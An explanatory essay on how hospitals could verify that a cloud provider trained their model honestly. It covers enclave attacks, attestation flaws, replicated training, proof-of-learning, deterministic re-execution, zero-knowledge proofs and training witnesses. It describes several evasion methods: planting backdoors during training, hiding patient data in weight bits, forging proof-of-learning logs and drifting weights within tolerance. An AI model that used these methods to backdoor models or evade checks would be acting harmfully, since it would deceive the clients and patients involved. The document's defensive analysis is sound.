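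| DDRop | A board costing $159 in parts, one brief visit, and control of the server's software | De Meulemeester and colleagues |
| Root secret extraction | Control of the server's software and firmware, on EPYC Milan | Shen and Qin |
| Mior | Control of the BIOS and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), plus a device such as a graphics card | The Hacker News |

Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues list who might get the access that DDRop needs, including data-centre technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit, and police or governments that compel the operator to cooperate. A cloud company that wanted to cheat would not need help from any of them, because it owns the building and controls the software.

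### What the manufacturers did

AMD and Intel do not intend their enclaves to withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the TEE.fail attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

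SecurityWeek reports that, after Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and said an encryption feature on some of its processors can give additional protection. Physical protection is reasonable advice for a bank with its own servers, but the hospitals can't follow it because their server is in the cloud company's building. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

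Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon, because manufacturers would have to change the encryption engine inside the processor. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack by encrypting the same data differently on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

AMD is fixing Mior, which needs no interposer and is among the threats AMD's design should withstand. AMD lists new security firmware dated August 2026, and as of November, it planned to send server makers the remaining update in December. The hospitals should wait until their server has both updates.

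*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked confidential computing, the use of enclaves to protect data and models, fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. The ranking doesn't measure how well current chips provide this protection.

### Whose machine is it?

An attacker needs physical access to only one machine with a genuine processor. They could keep it at home, break its protection, and use it to impersonate a server in a guarded data centre, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't identify who runs the machine.

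Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* adds a certificate, signed by the organisation that runs the machine, that contains the processor's unique identifier. Before sending any data, a hospital checks the attestation report as usual and then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

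This could also help with a weakness in how customers connect to enclaves. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on an attack in which a customer checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Sakurai suggests that matching identifiers would make it harder.

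TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation signing the certificate guards its machines properly. So it protects the hospitals from anyone impersonating the cloud company, but not from the company itself. If the hospitals don't want to rely on the company or its hardware, they need evidence that doesn't come from the server.

### Repeating random stretches of training

The obvious check is to train the model again somewhere else and compare. Jia and colleagues do this for random parts of the run, so the client pays for much less than a second full run:

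1. **Split the run.** The client divides training into short stretches, each with a fixed number of steps. One cloud provider, the primary server, trains through them in order and returns the weights after each.
2. **Pick stretches at random.** For some stretches, the client sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to other providers too.
3. **Compare the results.** Honest servers should return similar models. A server that was also training a backdoor should return one that stands out.

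Short stretches of training matter because small differences in hardware and randomness build up until even honestly trained models drift apart. Comparing how the models behave worked much better than the methods used in existing backdoor defences. The client needs no knowledge of the trigger and hardly any computing power of its own.

In one experiment, half the providers were malicious, and each of these inserted a different backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. It also worked with as few as three servers.

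These results assume that the malicious providers don't collude or happen to use the same backdoor. If two of three servers secretly belonged to one company and trained the same backdoor into their models, the honest server would stand out.

The client also has to repeat a stretch in which somebody cheated. Suppose it repeats each stretch with a probability of 10%, and the primary server tampers with 20 of them. The chance of repeating at least one tampered stretch is

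1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The chance depends heavily on how many stretches the attacker needs:

| Tampered stretches | Client repeats 10% | Client repeats 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

These are the chances of looking in the right place. The chance of catching the attacker is slightly lower, because a comparison can miss tampering. If each comparison caught tampering only 90% of the time, the 88% would fall to about 85%.

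An attacker's best strategy is to tamper with as few stretches as possible, probably late in the run, so that further honest training doesn't remove the backdoor. The hospitals should therefore always repeat the final stretch, along with others chosen at random, without telling the primary server which ones.

Repeating 10% of the training on each of two other servers adds about 20% to the computing bill, which seems affordable. Privacy is a bigger problem, because every provider that repeats part of the training needs the scans for that part. The hospitals could require each provider to use an enclave, but more companies would still have the scans, and a broken enclave at any of them could expose patients' data.

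Comparing models' behaviour can also fail to reveal data theft. If the primary server wrote patients' records into the lowest-order bits of the weights, the model would behave almost exactly like one trained with the agreed code.

### Checking the trainer's own log

With *proof-of-learning*, the hospitals wouldn't need several providers to train at once. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021, mainly so that a company could prove it had trained a model and not stolen it. The trainer keeps a log of the model's weights, saved at regular intervals, and the examples used in between. A checker later picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the next saved weights.

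Such a log was supposed to be secure because faking it would take at least as much computation as honest training. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues' *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* showed that faking it could take much less. Their attacker slightly alters the training examples until a short period of training leads from one chosen set of weights to the next. This should be harder to do against the hospitals, who have hashes of all the genuine scans and would notice altered ones.

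Even if the scans are hashed, a dishonest cloud company could exploit the checker's acceptance of results that are "close enough". Honest repeats on different chips don't match exactly, so the checker has to allow some difference. Suppose it allows a weight to differ by 0.001 at the end of each interval. The company could then move the weight 0.001 towards a value of its choice in every interval. Each check would pass, because each one starts from the weights in the log. After 500 intervals, the weight could have moved by 0.5.

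*Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) described ways to fake a log with even less computation. It concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works. Guo and colleagues also treat proof-of-learning as something an attacker can bypass.

### Making two runs match exactly

If two honest runs gave exactly the same weights, the checker wouldn't have to allow any difference between them. The hospitals could compare hashes of the weights, which would also catch a run that hid records in the low-order bits.

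To match, both runs need the same data order and random seed, which the hospitals should have generated together. They also need the same rounding, which can differ between chips that add numbers in different orders.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes these differences by calculating with extra digits and then rounding them off. If the runs round to three decimal places, 0.41237 on one chip and 0.41239 on another both become 0.412. This fails near a rounding boundary, since 0.41249 rounds to 0.412 but 0.41251 rounds to 0.413. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The auditor should follow the log only where its own value is also close to the boundary, or a dishonest trainer could use the log to change other values.

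With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same weights, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The hospitals' detector might well be about as large as the image model.

*Verde* (2025), by Arun and colleagues, gets exact matches by fixing the order of the calculations instead. It also has a cheap way to settle disputes. Suppose two providers train the model for 5,000 steps and return different weights:

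1. **Find the step.** A referee compares their hashes at step 2,500. If these match, the runs separated later, and if they don't, the runs separated earlier. Halving the range each time finds the first step that differs after at most 13 comparisons.
2. **Find the operation.** The referee narrows that step down to a single calculation on which the providers disagree.
3. **Repeat it.** The referee does that one calculation and rules against the provider that got it wrong.

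The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, even if all the others collude. This guarantee is much better than that of replicated training, but at least two providers have to do the whole training run.

The hospitals could combine this with enclaves by using two cloud companies, one with Intel processors and one with AMD. If one operator forged an attestation report and ran different code, its hash would differ from the other's and reveal the change. An attacker would have to break both enclaves to plant a backdoor unnoticed, but could still steal the scans by breaking either one, because copying them doesn't change the result.

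### Mathematical proofs of training

Allen and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct. Checking such a proof usually takes far less computing than repeating the computation. The server turns each training step into a set of equations and produces a short proof that the final weights satisfy all of them. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the data. The hospitals would not need a second provider or have to trust any chip.

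The difficulty is that the proof is slow to produce. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million weights, using only 16 images per step. At that rate, proving a run of 5,000 steps would take about 52 days. However long the training, the finished proof was about 1.6 megabytes and took a fraction of a second to check.

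These methods have become faster since then. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2025 system that takes less than a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. At one second each, 5,000 steps would take under an hour and a half, which would be acceptable for a small tumour detector. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a language model with 8 billion weights would take about 13 minutes per step, or 46 days for the same number of steps. Liu and Sharma call these methods usually too slow to be practical, and say each is specialised to particular training methods or model designs. The start-up might have to redesign its network so that a proof system could handle it.

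A zero-knowledge proof hides the scans from whoever checks the proof, but the server that generates it needs access to the scans. If the cloud company generated the proof outside an enclave, it could prove that it had trained the model correctly and still keep a copy of every scan.

### Which data went in?

Liu and Sharma's own system is faster because it fingerprints every step but repeats only a few. They designed it to let researchers show which data they trained on without everyone else having to repeat the training.

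During training, the system writes a chain of signed records called a *witness*. Each record contains a hash of the batch of data and fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The fingerprint before each update has to match the one after the previous update. The system also reruns randomly chosen updates to check that they followed the declared procedure.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the system first shrinks them. Take a row of two weights, (1, 2), and a fixed vector (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint is:

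1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2

If an attacker changes only the first weight, to 1.5, the fingerprint becomes 2.5. To keep it at 2.2, the attacker has to change both weights, for example to (1.4, 1.7). With more vectors, the attacker has to change more weights at once. With 100 suitable vectors, hiding a change to a row from the fingerprint would require altering at least 101 of that row's weights. Such a widespread change is easier to catch when the system repeats an update.

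Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. That model is about 200 times the size of the models in the zero-knowledge figures.

The hospitals can use the finished witness to check whether the training used a particular scan. For example, a hospital that withdrew a patient's scan before training could confirm that the server left it out. The hospitals can also look for data that nobody declared, such as a batch of marked scans that the cloud company had added. To rule out undeclared use of a scan, the checker needs access to the training data as well as the final model.

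The speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The security proof assumes that a cryptographically secure method protects the program that signs the records. The practical version instead scrambles the program and runs it on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it undetected. The cloud company would have full control of the machine and two weeks in which to attempt any of these. The hospitals could put the signing program in an enclave, but they would then rely on the server's hardware again.

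### When the agreed code contains the backdoor

Now suppose the cloud company is honest but the hospitals' review failed, and all three approved a loss function containing the corner-mark backdoor. The execution checks would give these results:

- **Attestation.** The enclave loads the agreed code, so the measurement matches.
- **VerifiableFL.** Every record contains the hash of the agreed code, and the hashes link up from the first batch to the final model.
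- **Replicated training.** Every honest provider trains the same backdoor, so none of the models stands out.
- **Proof-of-learning.** The checker repeats the agreed steps and gets the weights in the log.
- **Refereed re-execution.** The providers return identical weights, and the referee has nothing to settle.
- **Zero-knowledge proof.** The proof is valid, because the weights really do come from the agreed loss function.
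- **Training Witness.** The records list only the hospitals' own clean scans, which is accurate, because the code made the marked copies after it had loaded each batch.

All these methods compare the training run with the agreed code, so they can't find a fault in the code itself. If an engineer at one provider noticed a backdoor in the agreed code and quietly removed it, replicated training would show that provider's model as the one that didn't match the others. In *Verde*, the referee would find the step where the two runs diverged, repeat the calculation as the agreed code specifies, and rule against the provider that had removed the backdoor.

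The checks could still help after a clinic discovered the backdoor. The start-up might claim that its code was clean and that the cloud company tampered with the training. If the hospitals had kept the code and a reliable record of the run, they could show that the agreed code produced the model and that the start-up wrote the line that adds the mark.
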